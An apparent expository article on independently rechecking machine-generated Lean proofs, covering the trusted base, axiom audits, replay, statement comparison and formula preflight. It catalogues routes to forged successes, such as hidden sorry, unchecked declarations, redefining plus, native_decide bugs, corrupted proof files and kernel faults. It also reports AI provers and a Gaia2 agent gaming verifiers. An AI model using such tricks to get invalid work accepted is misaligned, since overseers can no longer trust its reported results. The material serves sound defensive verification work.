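# Independent kernel checking of machine-generated proofs

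## Proofs, kernels and certificates

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language precise enough for software to check every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. A small part of the assistant, the kernel, does the checking. Independent kernel checking means rechecking a finished proof with software separate from the system that produced it. The practice is older than machine learning, but it matters more now that language models and other learned systems write formal proofs. Developers train these systems to get their proofs accepted, and the systems may find ways to get invalid proofs accepted.

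Most of the examples below come from Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began in 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, an introduction for general readers, says that researchers can trust AI-generated proofs of lemmas (auxiliary results) without worrying about hallucinations, because Lean verifies them. This is roughly right, but "Lean" here refers to several programs that do different jobs, and a reader who wants to rely on the verdict that a proof is correct needs to know which of these programs the verdict depends on.

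### One theorem, from source text to kernel

The Lean tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* works through a conveniently small theorem: given that p holds and that q holds, "p and q and p" holds. With the symbol ∧ for "and", and with each assumption placed next to its proposition, the source text is:

```lean
theorem test (p : Prop) (hp : p) (q : Prop) (hq : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  exact hp
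  apply And.intro
  exact hq
  exact hp
```

The first line, up to the `:=`, is the statement. It introduces a proposition p with a proof `hp` and a proposition q with a proof `hq`, and the conclusion follows the last colon. The lines after `by` are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. `And.intro` is the rule that makes a proof of "a and b" from a proof of a and a proof of b. Applied backwards, it splits the goal into two smaller goals, p and q ∧ p. The line `exact hp` closes the first, a second use of `And.intro` splits the other, and the last two lines close the resulting goals.

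The tactics are only a recipe. Running them produces a proof term, which Lean will print on request:

```lean
fun p hp q hq => ⟨hp, ⟨hq, hp⟩⟩
```

This term is a function that takes the two propositions and their proofs and returns a nested pair, where the angle brackets abbreviate `And.intro`. Lean treats a proposition as a type and each proof of it as a member of that type, so checking a proof is the same as checking that a program returns a value of its declared type. Here `hq` has type q and `hp` has type p, so the inner pair has type q ∧ p and the outer pair has type p ∧ (q ∧ p), as the statement requires. If the outer pair had begun with `hq`, it would have had type q ∧ (q ∧ p), and the kernel would have rejected it.

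That calculation does not depend on where the term came from. The tutorial also gives a shorter script that proves the same theorem and yields exactly the same term.

The Lean reference manual describes several stages between the text and the kernel. A parser turns characters into a syntax tree. The elaborator then expands abbreviations, runs the tactics, fills in whatever the author left implicit and produces a fully explicit term in a much simpler core language. It does work that the kernel would otherwise have to do. For example, it rewrites recursive definitions in terms of a few primitive operations that always terminate, so the kernel doesn't need a termination checker. The kernel checks the resulting term. If it passes, Lean adds the theorem to the environment, which stores the definitions, theorems and axioms accepted so far, and later proofs may cite it by name.

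For the proof itself, only the kernel must be trusted. A buggy tactic or elaborator may produce a bad term, but that term will fail the kernel's type check. In slides from 2026, de Moura writes, "You only need to trust the small kernel."

The parser and elaborator also produce the core-language term that the kernel receives as the statement, and this term may not mean what a reader expects. Lean allows any file to define new notation, which takes effect from the next command on. A file could redefine ∧ to mean "or", and the kernel would then correctly check a proof of something other than what a reader takes the first line to mean. The environment needs some trust as well, since a proof that cites an earlier theorem relies on that theorem being correct. According to the reference manual, every ordinary route into the environment passes through the kernel, but Lean is open enough that a metaprogram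 (code that operates on Lean itself, as tactics do) could be written to add something unchecked.

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted verdict to be right. For the small theorem, it contains the logic, the kernel, the environment, the translation of one line of text, and the compiler, operating system and hardware underneath. The five lines of tactics are not part of it.

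### Axioms and `sorry`

An axiom is a constant that an author postulates without constructing it. A proof is a member of the proposition it proves, so postulating a member makes the proposition count as proved. The kernel cannot test whether a new axiom is true or consistent with the others. In Lean's *Axioms* chapter, one line declares an axiom of type `False`, and the next derives 2 = 5 from it.

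Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three axioms, which the chapter calls consistent.

- `propext` (propositional extensionality) makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, so that either can replace the other anywhere.
- `Quot.sound` concerns quotients, the construction that treats related objects as one. If a relation r holds between a and b, their classes are equal. Under "same remainder on division by 7", for example, 4 and 11 become the same element.
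- `Classical.choice` produces a member of any type that has at least one, without saying which member it is.

Together, the three axioms imply the law of the excluded middle (every proposition is true or false) by an argument known as Diaconescu's theorem. Most mathematicians use these axioms and the excluded middle without comment, and a Lean proof that depends only on these three axioms is considered normal.

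An author writes the placeholder `sorry` where a proof should go, intending to fill it in later. Lean prints a warning and elaborates the placeholder to an axiom called `sorryAx`, which provides a member of any type. If `sorry` replaces the five tactics above, the resulting term still has the required type, p ∧ q ∧ p, and the kernel accepts it. The kernel is working correctly, because acceptance means only that the statement follows from the axioms and earlier results in the environment, and `sorryAx` is now among the axioms the proof uses.

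A warning is easy to miss, particularly when the placeholder is in another theorem that the proof cites. The Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs notes that the editor shows double check marks, its usual sign of success, next to a theorem even if a lemma it depends on uses `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems. Comparing that list with a permitted set is called an axiom audit. For most mathematics, the permitted set is the three axioms above. If `sorryAx` appears in the list, the proof is unfinished somewhere.

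Some further axioms are mathematically harmless but enlarge the trusted base. A proof may speed up a long calculation by running it as compiled code and importing the answer as an axiom. The proof then depends on Lean's whole compiler, which is far larger than the kernel, and an outside checker without the compiler cannot confirm the step.

### De Bruijn's criterion and the LCF design

The idea of using a small program to check the output of a large one is about 50 years old and has two versions.

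The Dutch mathematician N.G. de Bruijn conceived the proof language Automath in 1968. Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, call it the first theorem prover that actually worked. People wrote the proofs, justifying each small step, and the machine checked them. In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, de Bruijn distinguished automated checking from automated proving and traced the wish for formal checking back to Leibniz and Boole. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, spelled out what is now called de Bruijn's criterion, which a proof assistant satisfies if a small, separate program can check its proofs. A proof may run to several megabytes, they observed, but the program can be small because it only checks whether each step obeys a small number of logical rules. Someone who doubts a result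 can then run a checker they trust, or write one.

Independent checking requires the proof assistant to keep its proofs, which was difficult in 1972. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, recalls that Robin Milner's first system, Stanford LCF, ran on a machine that could address little more than a megabyte, and stored proofs filled its memory. Milner stopped storing proofs in the successor, Edinburgh LCF. In a history of the project that Paulson quotes, Mike Gordon compares this method to a lecturer with a small blackboard rubbing out the early steps of a proof to make room for later ones.

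In the LCF design, the programming language prevents programs from creating theorems without proving them. Milner made "theorem" an abstract data type, meaning a type whose values a program can create only through a fixed list of operations. The starting values are instances of axioms, and the operations are the rules of inference. A tactic can be elaborate or careless, but the compiler will reject any code that would create a theorem another way.

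Paulson insists that the LCF approach is an alternative to de Bruijn's criterion, not a way of meeting it, and the difference matters considerably when checking a machine-generated proof. An LCF-style system leaves nothing for a second party to check, so its user has to trust the kernel that ran at the time. Meeting de Bruijn's criterion requires storing a certificate, a complete proof object that anyone can examine.

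Lean combines elements of the LCF and de Bruijn approaches. New declarations must pass through the kernel to enter the environment, much as in LCF, though Lean enforces this less strictly. Lean also keeps the proof terms, which makes external checking possible. Its core language is a version of the calculus of constructions, which de Bruijn's Automath helped to inspire.

### Why the prover can stay untrusted

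Checking a proof takes much less work than finding one. *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication* (Ma, Zhang and Cázares, 2026), a competition entry, describes a program for questions of the form "does this equation about a binary operation imply that one?" To show that the answer is no, the program must produce an operation that satisfies the first equation and violates the second. One problem needed an operation on eight elements, which is a table with 64 cells and eight possible entries in each, so there are 8⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, possible tables. The search failed in a two-minute attempt, but succeeded in 0.3 seconds after the team changed it to rule out bad tables early. Checking the table it found requires evaluating only 8³ = 512 cases if the first equation has three variables, plus one case in which the second equation fails.

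Proofs of positive answers are also usually harder to find than to check. The search has to choose among rules and lemmas at each step and may try many that fail, whereas the certificate contains only the choices that worked. Checking can still take a long time, because a short proof can require a long computation. According to the Lean reference manual, it is even possible to write code on which the type checker never stops. Anyone checking a proof therefore needs to set their own time limits.

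Because of this inequality, the search can be arbitrarily clever, opaque or faulty. In the competition, a judge program writes the formal goal, the solver submits a term, and Lean checks that the term has the goal as its type. A further pass inspects what the term depends on. Ma and colleagues found bugs in their solver, including one in how it read the two accepted symbols for the operation. They report that such a bug can waste time or lose a solution but can't get an invalid certificate accepted. They draw the same conclusion about the language model that the solver may call as a last resort, because its suggestions go through the same judge and so add nothing to the trusted base. The model was never needed in their archived runs, so this conclusion rests on the design and was not tested. The same argument applies to a system that consists only of a language model, because its proof term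 can be checked without understanding its weights or believing its explanations.

This requires that the checker be sound, as Ma and colleagues say, and that the prover cannot tamper with it. The second condition needs care in Lean, because a submission in source form is a program whose tactics can run arbitrary code during elaboration. A bad tactic can therefore interfere with the machine running the check, whereas a bad proof term can at worst fail the check.

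How seriously to take that possibility depends partly on the date. In 2022, Paulson imagined a contractor who conceals gaps in a verification, perhaps by tampering with how formulas are displayed, and thought that engineering a proof assistant against such people "smacks of paranoia". Lean's validation chapter now puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its "malicious" category, alongside deliberately misleading code, but reserves its most elaborate precautions for high-risk cases, such as unaligned AI and competitions with large rewards. The classification seems right for a learned prover even if one attributes no intentions to it, since training it to get proofs accepted can lead it to the same loopholes that a cheat would look for.

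### What "independent" can mean

People call a check independent when they mean rather different things by it, and each catches a different fault.

Rerunning the same kernel in a separate process, with nothing from the prover in its environment, exposes a theorem that was added to the original environment unchecked. It won't expose a mistake in the kernel's code, because both runs use the same code. Running the check on another machine addresses lower-level tampering, such as altered files or a doctored copy of Lean. According to the validation chapter, building a determined attacker's library without protection can compromise the user's system, after which no check run there can be trusted.

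Checking a proof with a second kernel guards against bugs in the first. Lean has kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and a forged proof that exploits a bug in one must also get past the others. The added protection depends on who wrote the second kernel and how. A programmer who translates an existing kernel line by line may well copy its mistakes, while another author who works from a written account of the logic, such as Mario Carneiro's 2019 thesis on Lean's type theory, is more likely to make different ones. All the kernels still implement the same logic and check the formula they receive, so none of them would detect an inconsistency in the logic or a badly stated formula.

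A full check runs these parts in a fixed order. Before reading any proof, the checking party runs a preflight on the original formula to confirm that it is well formed, fixed and worth proving. It then builds the prover's submission in a confined process with few permissions and exports the resulting declarations and proofs as plain data. Outside that process, a kernel in a fresh state replays the data one declaration at a time. The checking party then compares the resulting theorem with the original formula, and the theorem's axioms with the permitted set. The verdict is accepted, rejected, or unresolved if the check hit a limit or broke down before finishing.

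## How a false proof gets counted as a success

A forged success is a report that a prover proved the original formula when its submission contains no valid proof. The term covers accidents as well as cheating. A forged success can occur because the kernel accepts a step it should have rejected, but it happens more easily when the invalid part of the submission never reaches the kernel, when the kernel correctly checks something other than what the reader has in mind, or when someone misreads the result.

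*Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025) gives the common advice for verifying a long AI-written proof, which is to check that it compiles in Lean, check that `#print axioms` lists only the three standard axioms, and run `lean4checker`, a program that reads the compiled proofs from disk and sends every declaration through the kernel again. Some people also search the source text for forbidden words. Hatfield (2026), who ran Gemini 3 Flash on 297 problems, treated every compiler warning as an error, banned 19 words (`sorry`, `admit` and `native_decide` among them) and read the axiom list. Every way of passing off a false proof as a success gets past at least one of these checks, and a few get past all of them.

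### Unfinished proofs and added axioms

The easiest way to get a false proof counted as a success is to leave it unfinished with `sorry`. If the `sorry` is in a lemma from another file, the main file compiles without errors or warnings, and a text search of it finds nothing. Replay also accepts the proof, and only the axiom audit reveals that it depends on `sorryAx`.

Searching every file for `sorry` is a weak substitute for the audit. Rute (2025) notes in *A better Lean checker* that AI developers are sometimes surprised to discover that the placeholder has synonyms. A faulty tactic can also leave a placeholder in the proof term without the word appearing in the source. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) audited every compiled proof in their tests. They discarded up to 19 proofs from one set-up of the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B because the proofs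 depended on `sorryAx`, although all of them had passed the text search.

A proof that rests on a custom axiom gets counted as a success in much the same way. It compiles, contains no placeholder and survives replay, so only the audit exposes it. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) want benchmarks to ban axioms from problem files and from everything those files import. CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, would have to change because some of its problems use axioms, according to Rute.

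Which axioms to permit also depends on what the proof is for. The essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes someone who needs a proof to yield a verified, runnable algorithm. `Classical.choice` is harmless in ordinary mathematics, but a proof that uses it may show that an answer exists without giving a way to compute it.

### Declarations that never reached the kernel

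Limperg (2023), in *PSA about trusting Lean proofs*, presented a short metaprogram that adds an entry called `falso` to the environment, labeled as a theorem of type `False`, without sending it to the kernel. Lean treats everything in the environment as already checked by the kernel, so later proofs can cite `falso`, and any statement follows from a proof of `False`. Kevin Buzzard, who is working on a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, ran `#print axioms` on a theorem proved this way and found the list empty, because the command lists only axioms and `falso` is labeled as a theorem.

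Replaying each stored declaration through the kernel stops this. Within a day of Limperg's post, Scott Morrison had written a prototype that did so. It rejected `falso` with a type mismatch because the supposed proof of `False` was the proposition `False` itself, and a proposition isn't a proof of itself.

Eric Wieser noted in the same discussion that a badly written code generator could add unchecked entries by accident, without anyone cheating. He also suggested that Lean allows unchecked entries so that it can save an environment and reload it without checking everything again. Mario Carneiro had known of the trick for some time and saw it as inherent in Lean 4's architecture. He proposed treating a proof assistant as a "proof compiler", which turns high-level text into low-level proofs that a small, separate program must then check.

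The order of the checks matters because `#print axioms` runs in the same session as the submitted code. Carneiro warned that a Lean file can easily change what the command does. After a change to parallel processing in Lean 4.19, a bug also made the code that collects axioms silently skip some declarations. In the later discussion that Rute started, Carneiro judged this code correct provided that the kernel built the environment it reads. *SafeVerify*, a checker for untrusted submissions, therefore replays the file first and then audits the axioms of the replayed version, according to its documentation on Reservoir.

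Replay also doesn't test whether the claimed theorem exists. `lean4checker` confirms that the declarations in a file are correct, so an empty file passes because it has no incorrect declarations. Rute raised this about DeepSeek's hidden placeholders, for which many people had recommended `lean4checker`. Someone still has to check that the theorem is there and that its statement matches the original formula.

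### How Lean can prove that 1 + 0 = 0

Rute made the case for that comparison in May 2025 with an example of two lines. It depends on how Lean interprets the plus sign. Addition means different things for natural numbers, matrices and so on, so Lean looks up an "instance", a small record of which function `+` stands for on a given type. For the natural numbers, the standard instance points to `Nat.add`. The first line of the example supplies another:

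```lean
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
```

From here on in the file, `+` between natural numbers means multiplication, because Lean tries the most recent instance first. The word `local` keeps the change from spreading to other files. Then comes the theorem:

```lean
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The elaborator translates `1 + 0` into the general addition operation together with the new instance. The tactic `rfl` proves an equation when both sides compute to the same value. To check the proof, the kernel unfolds the left side, finds `Nat.mul 1 0`, computes 1 × 0 = 0 and compares the result with the right side. The two sides agree, so the kernel correctly accepts the proof, which is of a true statement about multiplication.

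The proof passes all the ordinary checks. The file compiles, the proof needs no axioms, and `lean4checker` replays the same correct term and accepts it. Printing the theorem doesn't reveal the problem either, because Lean displays the general addition operation as `+` whichever instance it uses, so the reader still sees "1 + 0 = 0".

To catch the trick, whoever checks the proof writes "1 + 0 = 0" in a separate file that the prover cannot change, and compares the two statements as core-language terms. The trusted version contains the standard instance and the submitted version contains `instNatAdd`, so they don't match. The definitions must be compared too. If the original statement uses a definition called `IsGood`, a submission could define something easier under the same name, and the two statements would still match symbol for symbol. For this reason `comparator`, a tool the Lean developers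 wrote to support competitions for AI provers, compares every declaration used in the statement, according to Reservoir's *Comparator*.

Without a trusted copy of the statement, a checker can only look for suspicious signs. One tool searches the source for phrases like "local instance" and "local notation", according to Reservoir's *LeanParanoia*, which warns that the tool cannot guarantee soundness. The search would catch Rute's line as he wrote it. But a non-local instance would also change the meaning of `+`, and a metaprogram could build the instance without the phrase appearing in the source.

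I think Wieser is right that a careful reader can't check a theorem's statement just by inspecting it, because its meaning depends on text the reader has no reason to open. Buzzard had argued in 2023 that checking the statement was the easy part. Even if a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to a million lines, he said, the statement would be short, and anyone could see that it contained no odd notation. Wieser answered that an instance hidden elsewhere in the million lines, one that makes every sum equal 5, would prove 2 + 2 = 5 without visibly changing the statement. Lean can print how it chose its instances, but that record often runs to thousands of lines.

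The problem also occurs in ACL2, another proof assistant. The same essay that discusses unwanted axioms shows an ACL2 proof of 1 + 1 = 3 that uses a command that makes the user responsible for soundness. The essay anticipates the objection that the meaning of plus has obviously changed and that people read a colleague's use of this command carefully. It responds that it assumes the proof was written by an AI with a tendency to exploit whatever earns reward, not by a competent or trustworthy colleague.

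### Proof by native evaluation

Lean can settle some statements by calculation. For example, a terminating procedure can determine whether a particular number is prime. The tactic `decide` proves such a statement by evaluating the procedure in small steps according to its logical definition, and the kernel can repeat that evaluation. This may be far too slow for a large calculation.

Lean's `native_decide` tactic uses native evaluation, which is faster than having the kernel do the calculation. According to Lean's documentation, the tactic compiles the decision procedure, runs it as an ordinary program and, if the answer is true, adds an axiom asserting that answer. The kernel checks how the rest of the proof uses the axiom but never repeats the calculation.

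The trusted base then includes Lean's compiler, the C compiler underneath, and every place where the library swaps one function for another. An attribute called `implemented_by` makes the compiler use a fast function in place of the one used in proofs, and Lean doesn't require a proof that the two agree. In Rute's discussion, Niels Voss counted hundreds of such substitutions and links to outside code in Lean and thought it very unlikely that all of them were correct.

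In *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)*, cmlsharp (December 2025) added up the array 1, 2, 3, starting from 0, with an instruction to stop at position 5. By the logical definition, Lean stops at the end of the three-entry array and gets 6. The compiled version returned the starting value, 0, because the stopping point was beyond the end. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the sum was 6, while native evaluation proved that it was 0, which is a contradiction.

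In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* used a similar mismatch. Trail of Bits, a security firm, found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. The fault was in a low-level function that extracts a slice of a string. For a one-byte slice at an extremely large position, the logical definition gives the empty string because nothing is there, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Ordinary evaluation therefore shows that the slice is empty, while native evaluation shows that it contains text. From this contradiction, anyone can derive Fermat's Last Theorem, or any other statement, in Lean.

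The editor showed its usual check marks next to the result. The axiom list, however, included `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, which records the compiled calculation, alongside the three standard axioms. An audit against the usual set of permitted axioms would have rejected the proof even if nobody had known about the string fault. All stable Lean versions up to 4.33.1 had the fault. The Lean team merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the fault about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days after the report.

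The axiom list has become a better record of native evaluation. In *soundness bug*, Carneiro (2023) derived a contradiction from a compiled function that read a random byte, and so could return true on one call and false on the next. The proof worked about one time in four, and its axiom list was empty. Carneiro suggested turning the evaluation function into an axiom so that it would appear there. Up to Lean 4.28, native evaluation used general axioms with fixed names. In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced a change that replaced these with a separate axiom for each calculation, so an audit can no longer permit native evaluation in general by allowing one or two fixed names. The user can click on an axiom's name to reach the tactic that added it.

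Banning native evaluation would rule out many legitimate uses. For example, the tactic `bv_decide` proves facts about fixed-width binary numbers by sending a problem to an outside solver and checking the solver's certificate with compiled code. The user must trust the compiled checker but not the solver. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* considers such fixed uses inside honest tactics generally trustworthy, but says that unrestricted use of `native_decide` can create invalid proofs.

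GasStationManager (2025), the pseudonymous developer of SafeVerify, reported that Aristotle, Kimina Prover and Claude Opus 4.5 all produce proofs with `native_decide`, and that most of these are benign. The axiom list shows that a proof relies on compiled code but not whether the code was right, so the audit cannot distinguish the benign proofs from the Fermat "proof". GasStationManager proposes counting a native step as verified only once someone has proved the same goal without it, and having AI systems look for these replacement proofs. That seems a sensible rule for machine-generated proofs, since it puts the burden on whoever wants the proof accepted.

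### Corrupted files, kernel faults and misread results

Even a replay depends on reading the proof correctly. Lean stores compiled proofs in `.olean` files, which `lean4checker` loads straight into memory without validating their format. A malformed object in such a file can cause kernel errors that no legitimate term could. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) used a malformed number to get a false proof past both `lean4checker` and SafeVerify. The proof failed in `comparator`, which first exports the proof as plain text and reads it back.

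A fault in the kernel is more serious, because it affects every check that uses that kernel. Lean's release notes describe one that Ramana Kumar discovered. The kernel handled certain nested data types incompletely, which let part of a declaration bypass the type checker. A proof that exploited this fault could pass even `comparator`. Nanoda, a separately written kernel in Rust, didn't have it.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes another, more limited kernel fault, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, and such code already has cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The fault didn't affect `comparator`, which builds the submission in a separate, confined process.

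Finally, the reported score can be wrong even when every check works. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the kernel as one step in a longer process, followed by a script that collects the results. If that script counts a proof as successful whenever it finds no error message, it will also count a run that crashed early, a file without the theorem, or a log from which a filter removed the error. The remedy is to require a positive verdict that names the theorem and to record anything else as rejected or unresolved.

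### Honest and malicious proofs

A proof needs more or fewer of these checks depending on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference calls a proof honest if its author is trying to create a valid proof. An honest proof and the tactics behind it may contain mistakes, but the proof contains no code meant only to get around the system, such as the debugging option that turns off the kernel's type check. Malicious code is written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the machine.

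The manual describes four levels of checking, each requiring less trust in the author than the one before. The editor's check marks are enough for people who wrote the proof themselves and trust their libraries. Printing the axioms is enough if the library authors are honest, and replay with `lean4checker` is enough if they are not "very cunningly malicious". The last level is `comparator` with an additional kernel.

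The manual treats every unreviewed AI proof as malicious but reserves `comparator` for high-risk cases, which isn't entirely consistent. Rute's two lines are a good reason to be stricter, because they take no cunning to write and still pass the first three levels.

Some people will find it absurd to call a language model "malicious", since it may intend nothing at all. The evidence so far partly supports them. Rute (2025) wrote in late December that AI systems exploiting Lean's quirks had been "rare so far". A commenter on the essay about adversarial robustness, who looks for custom elaborators in AI-written Lean code, hadn't seen a model try that kind of hack. If models are only careless, the checks for honest proofs might seem sufficient.

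Training can produce forged proofs without any intent to cheat. In Rute's account, a model tries millions of things in Lean, some of them happen to trigger a bug, and the model learns to repeat what worked. If one attempt in a million gets a false proof accepted by accident, ten million attempts will contain about ten such successes. Each gets the same reward as a real proof, so training makes it more likely to recur. On problems the model cannot solve with a real proof, these may be the only attempts that get any reward.

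*Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, reports a similar case outside mathematics. In a training experiment, the reward came from an automatic verifier that relied partly on a language model as judge. The agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions until the judge wrongly passed them. Adding a check on style stopped this. A language model is much easier to confuse than a proof kernel, so the case is weak evidence of how often Lean would fail, but it shows that training can find a loophole the developers hadn't planned for.

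Ammanamanchi and colleagues predict that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases reward. I think that is too strong. Chris Bailey remarked in Rute's discussion that DeepSeek's prover apparently didn't learn to use its winning trick everywhere. Loopholes also differ greatly in how easily a model could stumble on them. A tactic that fails in an unusual way may turn up in ordinary sampling, while corrupting a proof file takes several precise steps that earn no reward until the last one is in place. But people can already use models to help find such faults deliberately, as they did with GPT-5.6 models for both the string fault and Hulin's kernel fault.

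A model's intent helps predict which kinds of false proof are likely, but it doesn't change what a checker has to detect. A proof that relies on an unfinished lemma is incomplete whether the model left the lemma unfinished deliberately or by accident.

### Which check stops which route

The table lists the ordinary checks that each kind of forgery can pass. "Replay" in the middle column means replay from compiled files, as `lean4checker` does.

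| Route to a forged success | Ordinary checks it can pass | Check that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished proof in a dependency | Compiling the main file, searching its text, replay | Axiom audit |
| Custom axiom | Compiling, searching for `sorry`, replay | Axiom audit |
| Declaration added without a kernel check | Compiling, axiom list | Replay from a fresh state, including the prover's own imported files |
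| Changed meaning of the statement | Compiling, axiom list, replay | Comparison with a trusted copy of the statement and its definitions |
| Wrong answer from compiled code | Compiling; since Lean 4.29 also replay, which accepts the answer as an axiom | Axiom audit |
| Corrupted proof file | Compiling, axiom list, replay | Export to plain text before replay |
| Kernel fault | Compiling, axiom list, replay, and in some cases comparison with a trusted statement | A corrected kernel, or a second kernel without the same fault |
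| Script that misreads a failure | Any check whose result the script misreads | A required positive verdict that names the theorem |

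## Fixing and testing the formula before the proof is read

Comparing a submission with a trusted copy of the statement only helps if the trusted copy is right. Testing that copy beforehand has several names, including "formula preflight". *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) recommends "challenge files", which contain a theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof. Rute thinks they are useful even without a tool that reads them, because they give everyone the same target. *M2F* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing textbooks, calls the human audit of the statements a "faithfulness gate". *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) freezes its theorems before asking a language model to prove them.

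Put together, these practices give a procedure with seven steps:

1. Write the statement in a file that the prover cannot change and that imports only trusted files.
2. Parse and type-check it, with `sorry` as the proof.
3. Confirm that it has no free variables and uses only permitted symbols.
4. Pin the statement and all its definitions with a hash.
5. Bound its size, counted after expansion.
6. Try to derive a contradiction from its hypotheses.
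7. Try to prove its negation.

The formula is fixed first partly for security. Reservoir's page on `comparator` warns users not to compile the submission, or any other potentially hostile file, before running the tool. Such code could rewrite the challenge file to state a different theorem.

### What the type checker lets through

Type-checking rejects nonsense such as "7 and p", but it accepts many statements that their authors would call mistakes. Rute mentions one of the simplest, which is to put inconsistent variables before the theorem. For example:

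```lean
variable (n : Nat) (h : n < 0)
include h

theorem target : n = n + 1 := sorry
```

The theorem on the last line has a valid proof, even though it looks false. The first two lines add to the theorems that follow a natural number n and the assumption that n is less than 0. The full statement is "for every natural number n, if n < 0, then n = n + 1", which is true because no natural number is less than 0. Whoever runs the preflight should have Lean print the theorem's complete type, which shows the extra assumption, rather than rely on the line that begins with `theorem`.

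Free variables need similar care, because "n < m" is neither true nor false until something fixes n and m. Lean's kernel accepts only closed statements, but the elaborator may have closed them in an unintended way. With the `autoImplicit` option on, Lean can bind an undeclared name by adding "for every" in front of the statement, so a misspelled type may become an arbitrary type. The list of variables in the printed statement shows this too.

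The permitted symbols are those whose meaning someone has already checked. For a statement about prime numbers, they might all come from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, but research problems often need definitions that Mathlib lacks. In December 2025, Joseph Myers pointed out in Rute's discussion that Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, had over 4,000 lines of supporting Lean files still to be moved into Mathlib. He noted that people may need to prove many facts about a new definition before they can be confident that it means what it should. For instance, a definition of "planar graph" ought to include a triangle and exclude five points that are all joined to one another. Proving such facts is slow, but it tests whether the definition has its intended meaning, which type-checking does not.

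### Locking the theorem with a hash

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, and in practice any change to the data changes the string. A hash of the formula's source text would stay the same if the plus sign were redefined elsewhere, so the hash should cover the core-language term and the definitions it uses. The checking party should also record the versions of Lean and its libraries.

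Cao and colleagues use hashes in a framework for problems in control engineering. A barrier function can show that a machine whose state follows known equations will never enter an unsafe region. The function must be at least 0 wherever the machine can start, below 0 throughout the unsafe region, and increasing along the machine's path wherever it equals 0. It then never falls below 0 along the path, so the state stays out of the unsafe region. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposes the function, and the framework turns each requirement into a separate theorem, called an obligation.

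In the running example, the state is a point (x₁, x₂) that starts within 3/5 of the origin and must stay more than 1 away from the point (2, 2). The model proposed the function 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is at least 1 − 9/25 = 16/25 in the starting region. Every unsafe point is at least 2√2 − 1 ≈ 1.83 from the origin, so the function is below −2 there. The other two obligations were to show that the machine's controls stay within their limits and that the function increases on the circle where it equals 0. SMT solvers, which search for counterexamples to arithmetical and logical formulas, settled every obligation except the last, which contains a cosine. The only suitable solver for that one timed out after 30 seconds.

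The framework then passed the theorem to Lean and asked the model for a proof. The model could return only helper lemmas and the proof body, which is the part after `:=`. The framework checks the hashes of the proposed function and the list of obligations before verification begins. It accepts a proof only if the proof compiles, leaves the theorem's hash unchanged and depends on no axioms beyond the usual three. The model's first two attempts failed because of a wrong lemma name and a misapplied lemma, and the third passed. If too many attempts had failed, the obligation would have stayed unresolved. The model could then have proposed another barrier function, which would have had to meet the same safety requirements.

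The framework verified 81 of 105 test problems. That figure doesn't measure the lock's effect separately, but another comparison by Cao and colleagues shows why a fixed statement matters. Five earlier tools had between them certified 19 of the 51 systems they supported, each under its own conditions. Some of these conditions were slightly easier to meet because they left out a small region around the origin or allowed a numerical tolerance. When the team rechecked the 19 results under the exact conditions, 11 passed, four were inconclusive and four failed.

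A strict lock can also reject good proofs. In *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, a discussion started by Patel (2025), Eric Wieser explained that the same text in two files can elaborate to different core terms, because Lean may already have stored auxiliary declarations under other names. An exact comparison would then treat the statements as different. This happens less often if the system inserts each proof under a statement it has already elaborated, instead of asking the prover to write the statement out again.

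### Why file size is the wrong bound

A formula can be too large to process even when its file is tiny. Take a proposition p and repeatedly join the latest formula to a copy of itself:

f₀ = p, and fₖ₊₁ = fₖ ∧ fₖ

So f₁ is p ∧ p, and f₂ is (p ∧ p) ∧ (p ∧ p). Forty levels take 41 short lines, which fit in less than a kilobyte. A program can also store them compactly in memory by keeping one copy of each formula and having the next formula point to it twice. This takes 41 nodes, one for p and one for the ∧ at each level.

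Written out in full, each formula contains two copies of the previous one plus one new ∧. If T(k) is the number of nodes in the formula at level k, then T(0) = 1 and T(k + 1) = 2T(k) + 1, which gives T(k) = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. At level 40, the formula has 2⁴¹ − 1 = 2,199,023,255,551 nodes, or about 2.2 trillion.

A program that remembers which nodes it has processed finishes after 41 nodes, while one that follows every pointer as if it led to a new node makes 2.2 trillion visits. At a billion visits per second, that takes about 37 minutes, and twenty more lines of text would raise it to about 73 years. A one-megabyte file limit would let both formulas through, though it might well reject a long but harmless list of definitions.

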